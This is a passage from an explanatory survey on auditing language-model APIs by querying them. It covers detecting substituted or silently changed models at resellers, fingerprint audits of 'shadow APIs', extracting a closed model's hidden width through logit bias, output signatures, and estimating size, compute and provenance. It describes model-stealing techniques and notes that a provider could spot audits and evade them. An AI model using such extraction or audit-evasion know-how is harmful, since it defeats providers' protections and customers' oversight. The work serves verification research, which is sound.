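| 1% | 89.9% | 750,000 |

Unintentional errors can also affect only some replies. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. By the same calculation, detecting a fault in 16% of replies takes about 39 times as many samples as detecting one that affects every reply.

An auditor can do better if the substitute sometimes gives a reply that the genuine model almost never gives. One such reply is strong evidence however many genuine replies surround it. If the substitute gives a telltale reply with probability $r$, each query reveals it with probability $qr$, and the chance of seeing none in $m$ queries is about $e^{-qrm}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the auditor needs

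$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{qr}$$

queries, which grows only as $1/q$. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this calculation for a small Qwen model quantised to 4 bits. With one prompt that draws varied answers, the telltale rate was 0.42, so about 72 queries would be enough if the quantised copy supplied 10% of replies. With a less varied prompt the rate was only 0.06, barely above the false positive rate of about 0.05.

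*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also looks at the tail of the distribution, meaning replies the claimed model would rarely produce. Its test detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests and met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested. These results are far better than the MMD test's, but the method still requires scoring the replies on a local model.

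### Watching one endpoint for silent changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones. This works for closed models too, but it can't show that the endpoint was serving the right model to begin with. Detecting changes matters because people rely on evaluations of a particular version. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an undisclosed change, customers may be using a different model from the one described in compliance documents.

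Some APIs return log-probabilities, which make monitoring very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in batches and on different hardware, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several calls. It then measures how far these averages have moved since an earlier period and uses a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain the shift.

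The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. It reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The method was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. In one comparison, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

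Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the causes remain unknown. The method also requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

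Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest reply. At low temperature these prompts amplify tiny changes. If the two tokens' scores differ by $g$, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

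at temperature $T$. When the scores are tied, the model picks each token half the time. If an update then moves the scores apart by just 0.05, the probability rises to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. A handful of replies is enough to notice the second shift.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. This search found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best version of the MMD test cost $67 and reached 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, eight changed. One changed because its provider, Together AI, had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, according to the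 company's public changelog.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) limits the false alarms that build up over repeated checks by using e-values, which are evidence scores whose expected value is at most 1 if the endpoint has not changed. An auditor can multiply these scores as new data arrive. If the endpoint has not changed, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks.

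### Long conversations

Most of these tests collect their reference replies in fresh conversations, but a model's replies also depend on what has already been said. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) asked nine models the same questions in fresh conversations and late in long ones, then compared the replies. Every endpoint served the claimed model, yet a standard MMD test rejected each model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When both samples came from fresh conversations, the rejection rate was only 1% to 11%. Gemma-3-27B, for example, usually picked 3 as a random digit in a fresh conversation and 7 in a long one.

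Conversation history can also make a real substitution harder to detect, because a model that takes over another model's conversation starts to imitate its style. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5 after four turns, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.72. When the replacement was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Resellers have a strong incentive to switch models mid-conversation because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each turn, which makes later turns the most expensive. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

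In Tian's solution, called Lineup, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official API four times at each turn, so that the official replies follow the same history as the reseller's. A classifier scores how closely each of the five replies resembles the claimed model's output, and the auditor ranks them by score. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places.

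One turn can't prove much, because an honest reply comes last a fifth of the time. Lineup therefore turns each rank into a number $u_t$, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for an honest reseller and small when the reply looks out of place. It combines $k$ turns with Fisher's statistic:

$$-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t$$

For an honest reseller, this follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, so the auditor can set the threshold without data from honest resellers.

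Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each with three possible substitutes. The false positive rate was 5.6%, and after four audited turns the test detected 81% of the substitute sessions. Auditing one Sonnet session cost about $0.45. A variant that replaced the ranks with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) computed on the classifier's internal representation of each reply detected every substitute session, with a false positive rate of 5%.

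Mixing is a problem for Lineup too. In tests on open-weight models, it caught only about 35% of sessions after eight turns when each later reply had a one-in-four chance of coming from the substitute. Lineup also needs recent references, because providers change their systems often enough that official replies may be out of date a day later. When Tian collected the references two to four days after the reseller's replies, Lineup rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

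### What a rejection or a pass means

A rejection means the endpoint's outputs differ from the reference's, but it doesn't identify the cause. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral-7B every time. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Miao and colleagues add that a hidden system prompt, a search tool or changed sampling settings can all cause a rejection even if the provider is serving the right weights.

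The auditor can rule out some of these causes by choosing a suitable test. When Tian scored replies by their likelihood under the claimed model, Lineup rejected every session in which the provider had changed the temperature. With the classifier's score, it was mostly insensitive to changes in temperature, system prompt and numerical precision. The likelihood score suits a customer whose contract specifies an exact configuration, and the classifier score suits one who only wants to know which model is answering.

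*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing an equality test does not prove that an endpoint serves the claimed model, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

A given test can miss some differences between models no matter how many replies the auditor collects. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but both letters are equally common in each position, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) based on matching positions is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference tend to need far more samples.

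A provider that recognises an audit can also use the genuine model to answer it. This is one reason Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware a stronger safeguard than any test of outputs.

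## What have audits of commercial services found?

*Real Money, Fake Models* is the first systematic audit of unofficial API resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. These services sell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't document where their access comes from. Researchers at CISPA, a German computer security institute, studied them between September and December 2025.

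The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model API, 21 used a shadow API. By searching GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, they eventually found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that relied on them. Of those papers, 116 had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

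The audit covered three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which makes 24 endpoints. The worst results were for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. Some other endpoints performed nearly as well as the official ones. Reseller E's accuracy on the science and mathematics benchmarks was only 2.64 points lower on average.

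Safety results differed too. On one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), Gemini-2.5-flash's harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how harmful the official model's answers could be.

### Eleven mismatched fingerprints

The researchers used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. LLMmap finds the nearest signature in a database, which in this case covered 60 models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the nearest signature belonged to a different model from the one advertised. The table lists these mismatches, and its last column shows how far the official endpoint was from the advertised model's own signature.

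| Sold as | Reseller | Nearest match | Distance to match | Official distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.0 | 17.5 |
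| Gemini-2.0-flash | E | Gemini-2.5-flash | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.7 | 17.0 |

In the most striking mismatch, LLMmap twice matched GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. These matches are too loose to identify the model. The researchers treat even a correctly named match as suspicious if its distance is more than 1.25 times the official one, or about 16.4 for GPT-5, and both GLM matches are well above that. A fairer comparison would use the distance between a known GLM-4-9B endpoint and the GLM-4-9B signature, but the paper doesn't report it.

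The benchmark scores are stronger evidence that the two endpoints weren't running GLM-4-9B. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. A 9-billion-parameter chat model almost certainly couldn't come that close, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 3.33% on the same problems. The length of reseller E's replies also varied about as much as GPT-5's, with a standard deviation of 3,920 tokens compared with 4,065 for GPT-5.

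These endpoints may have been running GPT-5 with a hidden system prompt or different settings, or a strong model that wasn't in the database. Different models may also have answered the fingerprinting prompts and the mathematics problems. Reseller E draws on more than 54 suppliers, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the model changed over time.

The match between reseller H's DeepSeek-Chat and Google's Gemma-2-9B is doubtful for a similar reason. H's endpoint and the official one were both right or both wrong on 94.3% of MedQA questions. The figure was 96.7% for reseller E, whose DeepSeek-Chat matched the correct signature, and 87.0% for reseller A, whose endpoint matched an older DeepSeek model. On a set of legal questions, H agreed with the official endpoint more often than E did. An unrelated small model would be very unlikely to do that, so H was probably serving some version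 of DeepSeek-Chat, at least for those questions.

The fourth match to another developer's model is more convincing. Reseller H's GPT-4o-mini was closer to the Qwen2.5-7B signature than OpenAI's own endpoint was to the GPT-4o-mini signature. The reseller's endpoint also had sharply lower accuracy on AIME 2025. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 3.33% on AIME, compared with 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The two models were less than two points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a customer who tried only questions like those would have noticed little difference. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for this endpoint.

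The other seven matches were to models from the same developer, and four of those models were more expensive than the one sold. For example, reseller H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, but OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-5, the model LLMmap identified. A reseller paying list prices would lose money on that substitution, so a fingerprinting error seems more likely. Reseller A's Gemini-2.0-flash is an exception, because A charged about seven times Google's price for that model, which was more than enough to cover the price of Gemini-2.5-flash.

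The two DeepSeek-Reasoner cases make more commercial sense. DeepSeek-Chat skips the long reasoning that DeepSeek-Reasoner generates before answering, so serving it instead saves a lot of computation. Reseller A's version scored 38.89 points below the official one on AIME 2025, as one would expect if that reasoning were missing.

The researchers write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" the identity of the model behind an endpoint. They use the term "deceptive model claims" for cases where the advertised name does not match the evidence, but they do not claim to know what the operator intended.

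### How much a flag proves

To measure the error rates of their tests, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that secretly served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. The equality test of Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged the claimed model 4.67% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.67% of the time.

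How much a flag proves also depends on how common cheating is. If a share $p$ of endpoints serve substitutes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{substitute} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.03\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an auditor runs LLMmap on 1,000 endpoints, and one in ten serves a different model from the one advertised. The test flags 95 of the 100 endpoints with substituted models and 27 of the 900 others, so 95 of the 122 flagged endpoints, or 78%, have real substitutions. If only one in a hundred serves a different model, the test flags about 10 endpoints with substituted models and 30 others, and the share falls to 24%.

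Requiring both tests to flag an endpoint greatly reduces false positives. If the tests' errors were independent, both would flag an endpoint serving the claimed model only about 0.14% of the time, but this rule would miss 23% of substitutes.

| Share of endpoints that cheat | Probability of a substitute after an LLMmap flag | After flags from both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 85% |

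The last column is optimistic, because a hidden system prompt could cause both tests to flag the same honest endpoint.

A 3% false positive rate would produce less than one false flag on average among the 24 reseller endpoints, so chance can't explain the eleven that were flagged. But the researchers measured that rate on endpoints they built themselves. Real resellers may add prompts or change settings while still serving the right model, which would make false flags more common. If the false positive rate for resellers were 20%, about eight of the eleven flags would be real substitutions. The controlled check also provides little evidence about models missing from the database, because all the substitutes the researchers used were in it.

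The equality test adds independent evidence that these endpoints behaved differently from the official ones. The researchers compared replies on up to four benchmarks per model, and the test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. If all the endpoints had matched the official ones, it would have found a difference in about three. Ten of the eleven mismatched endpoints failed on at least two benchmarks.

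An endpoint can pass both tests and still perform much worse than the official model. Reseller A's Gemini-2.5-pro matched the right fingerprint at exactly the same distance as the official model and passed the equality test on AIME 2025, but its accuracy on those problems was 40 points lower. All three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints also matched the right fingerprint, although their accuracy on MedQA was less than half the official model's.

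The researchers suggest that the resellers served the real Gemini-2.5-flash with thinking turned off or reduced. That may be part of the explanation, but DeepSeek-Chat scored 73% on the same questions without thinking, so it would be surprising if this alone lowered Gemini's score to 37%. Settings that cut replies off before the final answer could also lower scores. The three resellers' scores were within a point of each other, which suggests a shared cause.

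Customers can't rely on price to find an honest reseller. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, although they could easily have missed a modest one in such a small sample. Some resellers outside the study now display "model verification passed" badges, but a single test can't establish which model a reseller will serve next week.

### Developers accused of serving a rival's model

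Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused two Chinese developers of presenting Claude's answers as their own models'. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude during one ten-day period and showed the replies to users who thought they were using Kimi. The requests passed through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

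According to the report, DeepSeek was more selective. It searched incoming requests for text that identified third-party coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed requests from some users of those tools to Claude Opus. Anthropic alleges that both companies also saved exchanges to train their own models.

Anthropic made this discovery through its own records, not through tests by Moonshot's or DeepSeek's customers. Anthropic says it generally uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, then traces the activity to a particular organisation. It also had the forwarded prompts, which included live passwords and internal code from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic writes that this engineer "had no way of knowing" where the requests were going.

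A customer could in principle have detected the forwarding by comparing the service's replies with those of a local copy of Kimi, but only if enough of the customer's own requests were among those forwarded. DeepSeek's alleged method would have been even harder to detect. An auditor who sent ordinary test prompts straight to the API would have received DeepSeek's own replies, because the prompts wouldn't have contained the text that triggered forwarding. The auditor would have had to run the test through the same coding tools that the affected customers used.

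Some uses of another company's model leave no trace in the replies, so customers can't detect them by querying the service. Anthropic says that Xiaomi also fed its customers' conversations into Claude, but only after Xiaomi's own model had answered them.

Outsiders can't check the allegations by querying Kimi or DeepSeek today, because the alleged forwarding took place months ago and the evidence is in Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also competes with both companies. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours.

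The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* later reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) added that regulators had questioned staff but had not decided on any penalty, and that neither company had commented publicly as of September 22. The regulator can presumably demand the companies' server logs, which would test Anthropic's account much better than any set of prompts could.

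### Disclosed routing and open-weight hosts

A provider can pass requests to another model without deceiving its customers if it tells them, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 4.8. The CISPA researchers did not count OpenRouter as a shadow API because it discloses how it routes requests to other companies.

Disclosed and secret routing can produce identical replies. An equality test that compared Fable 5's endpoint with only Fable 5's own answers could reject the endpoint even though Anthropic was routing requests as it had announced. An auditor therefore has to test the provider's claim as stated, including its exceptions.

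Auditors can check a reseller of Fable 5 fairly simply by comparing its answers with those from Anthropic's own endpoint, which applies the same exceptions to the same prompts. Checking Anthropic itself is much harder. If the company sent more requests to Opus 4.8 than it disclosed, customers would notice only weaker answers on some tasks, which the announcement had already led them to expect.

Companies that host open-weight models are easier to check because auditors can run a reference copy of the model themselves. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of the 31 such endpoints they tested (35%), when chance would account for only one or two. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 46% in the shadow API audit, because an equality test can flag a host that runs the right model badly, whereas the 46% counts only endpoints whose fingerprints matched a different model.

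If Anthropic's allegation is true and some of the forwarded requests came through Moonshot's official API, the reference scores that Moonshot publishes for Kimi hosts may have been based partly on answers from Claude. An auditor can avoid this risk by running the published weights directly.

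## Can queries reveal a model's architecture, size or training compute?

In early 2024, two research groups independently showed that a customer could measure one part of a closed model's architecture, its hidden width, through its API. The hidden width is how many numbers the model uses to represent the text so far at each step. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the exact width of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used much the same method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders have not found a method nearly as precise for measuring a model's total size or training compute.

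### Measuring the hidden width

Before choosing each token, a model produces a hidden vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit:

$$z = Wh$$

The list of scores $z$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 in all, but only $d$ numbers determine it, and $d$ may be just a few thousand. The lists a customer collects span a space of at most $d$ dimensions, however many prompts the customer sends.

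Take a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The customer sees only the scores (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (3, −1, 2, 4). The third list is exactly twice the first minus the second, and every later list will be a combination of the first two. Singular values measure how far a set of lists extends in each independent direction. For these three lists they are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0, and since two are nonzero, the width is two. With a real model, rounding errors make the remaining values tiny instead of zero, so researchers count the values before a sharp drop.

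Real APIs don't return the full list of scores. At best they give log-probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens. Both groups got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. If an API reports the top five tokens, the customer can add a large bias $B$ to four tokens to push them into the top five. The reported log-probabilities $y$ then give each token's score relative to the token $R$ that was originally the likeliest:

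$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The customer repeats this with other tokens until the list is long enough. Finding the width takes scores for slightly more than $d$ tokens on slightly more than $d$ prompts. Carlini and colleagues got these results:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
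| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement. The guess is reasonable but a much weaker result, especially since babbage-002's width isn't a power of two.

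A model's width doesn't determine its parameter count. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token. Its total could be far higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks (experts) but runs only a few on each token.

A provider can also fake a larger width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise. Even if the provider fakes nothing, the measured width may overstate how much information reaches the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that this happens when the model first passes its data through a narrower nonlinear layer.

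OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. The method is about ten times cheaper when a customer can use logit bias and log-probabilities together, so providers can defend against it by forbidding that combination. With logit bias alone, a customer can still raise a token's score until the model picks it, then work out the original score from the amount of bias needed. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the simplest version of this would take 800,000 calls to recover one full list of scores, but Carlini and colleagues found much faster versions. Neither group knew a way to recover the scores without logit bias.

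### Signatures in the final layer

The space that a model's scores span can also serve as a signature, because two models almost never span the same space. Finlayson and colleagues could tell which saved version of a small model had produced an output, even when the candidates came from neighbouring points in the same training run. But anyone who can measure this space through an API can also forge the signature by inventing scores that lie inside it.

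*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then multiplies the vector by $W$, which stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Every list of scores the model produces lies on that ellipse.

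Suppose the toy model normalises its hidden vectors to length one. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) gives the scores (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2). The first two scores equal the hidden vector, so a checker can confirm that their squares add up to 1. A forger who knew only the two-dimensional space might offer (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which fits the space but fails the check because the squares of the first two scores add up to 0.5.

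In tests of the signature on four open-weight models, each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The checker needs only one output and doesn't need the prompt or most of the weights. However, the checker does need the parameters of the final layer, and the API has to give log-probabilities for at least $d$ tokens at a single step.

Those parameters can in principle be extracted from an API, but the time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the model's width. The researchers extracted them from a model with a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, the same fit would take about 69 billion times as long. The researchers therefore suggest that a developer could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, which would use it like a secret key to check where outputs came from.

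The ellipse signature protects against an impostor who doesn't have the model, but not against the developer, who holds the key and can put any output on the ellipse. A developer could also retrain the earlier layers without changing the signature, as long as the final layer stayed the same. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that an impostor must recover the ellipse to fake an output. It proposes a signature based on how the model ranks tokens, and any change to the weights changes this signature completely.

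Few customers can use these methods now. In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

### Estimating size from speed, tokens and facts

Without log-probabilities, outsiders have to estimate size from indirect evidence. One approach uses a service's speed and price. To generate a token, a server normally reads every active weight from memory. If it can read 4 trillion bytes per second and stores each weight in one byte, a model with 100 billion active weights can generate at most about 40 tokens per second for one customer. But if the provider has quantised the weights to half a byte each, a model with 200 billion active weights could reach the same speed. Estimates from price also depend on the provider's profit margin, which outsiders don't know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026)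 puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

The way a model splits text into tokens is better evidence of its family than of its size, because a developer can use one tokeniser for models of any size. Ox Alpha, for example, split text like other GLM models despite its different architecture. Vocabulary size helps determine the size of $W$, but with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that matrix has only about 410 million parameters, a small share of the total in most models.

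Li's own method estimates a model's size from its knowledge of rare facts. A model can't work out the year an obscure bridge opened, so it has to store the date, and larger models can store more such facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy, but five extra percentage points of accuracy roughly double the estimate.

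To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. But the method put Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar relationship between size and factual recall, but Llama models recalled more facts than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled fewer. Factual recall therefore also depends on training data and methods, which an outsider can't measure for a closed model.

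Refusals also cause errors in size estimates. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li doesn't believe the model shrank that much, because the later versions decline to answer far more often. A developer could make a model look smaller by training it to say "I don't know".

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses famous texts instead. Nikolić gives a model short fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and measures how often it correctly predicts the next word. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. In a test that held out each of 19 dense models (which use all their parameters on every token) in turn, every size estimate was within a factor of two of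 the actual size.

Mixture-of-experts models are much harder to size. Nikolić offers only lower bounds for them. On 16 open-weight models, all the bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and a bound of 111 billion parameters isn't very informative for a model with a trillion. "Size" is also ambiguous for these models because it can mean total or active parameters. Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in their factual recall and active parameters only 41%, whereas generation speed depends mainly on active parameters. Size estimates based on recall and on speed can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

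The two recall methods disagree about closed models, as these estimates in parameters show:

| Model | Rare facts (Li), with 90% interval | Famous texts (Nikolić) | Lower bound (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9 trillion) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4 trillion) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1 trillion) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
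| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (0.24–2.5 trillion) | 563 billion | 405 billion |

The lower bounds don't contradict Li's figures, and Nikolić warns that the middle estimates can be far too low for mixture-of-experts models. But the methods rank models differently by size. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić estimates that it is about one-seventh the size. These methods could probably expose a 9-billion-parameter model sold as a trillion-parameter one, but they can't show whether a developer has overstated a model's size by half.

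### Training compute

Claims about training compute matter because some legal duties apply only to models above a set number of operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ for new rules, which would also apply only to large companies. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute used to train a model on text as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model was trained on. Speed and price give a rough idea of $N$, but a model's replies don't show how many tokens it was trained on. A developer could train the same architecture on ten times as much text, using ten times the compute, and an outsider would see only a better model. Reinforcement learning then adds compute that the formula doesn't include.

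On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) noted that Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning, and worried about what such a low figure meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of Claude's training compute, lowered them in a reply. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The new guess was about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. By the rule of thumb, the first guess gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the second about 7 × 10²⁵, on opposite sides of a 10²⁶ threshold. To reconcile the new guess with Anthropic's prices, Nesov assumed that its servers run less efficiently. The models' behaviour had not changed and could not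 have shown which guess was closer.

Outsiders could once use a model's capability as a rough guide to its training compute, because more capable models generally took more compute. Reinforcement learning has weakened that link. Kaplan's post compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. A lower loss usually takes more pretraining compute, yet OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than its o3, scored 137 to o3's 149. These figures show that a high score is poor evidence of a large pretraining run, though they don't show that capability rose without more compute, since reinforcement learning uses compute too.

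Better training methods have further weakened the link between scores and compute. Li found that scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size. An outsider who learned the relationship from 2025 models would therefore tend to overestimate the compute behind a 2026 model. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that relying only on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models.

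McCandlish also said that the lower threshold Anthropic favours could bring more Claude models under regulation. This makes the disclosure more believable, since a company that understated its compute to escape regulation would have little reason to ask for a lower threshold. But the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models, and Nesov thinks it is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more than 10²⁶, which customers can't check by querying them.

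## Can queries show that one model was built from another?

Two models can behave alike for three reasons. One developer may have fine-tuned the other's model, which means starting from its weights and training them further. The developer may instead have distilled the other's model, which means training on its answers without having its weights. Or both developers may have trained on much the same public text.

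The difference matters in practice. Meta requires products that use its Llama 3 models to acknowledge that they are "Built with Meta Llama 3", as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Distillation can breach a provider's terms of service, but a developer doesn't need a rival's permission to train on the same public web pages.

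### Comparing a suspect with unrelated models

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the new model often picks the same next token as its parent. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, though, so an agreement rate means little by itself. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, get a baseline from control models, which are comparable models that the suspect certainly wasn't built from. Their test has four steps:

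1. The auditor sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and the controls. The prompts must have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. The auditor compares only the first token of each reply. The similarity between the suspect $g$ and the alleged parent $f$ is the share of the $T$ prompts on which they match:

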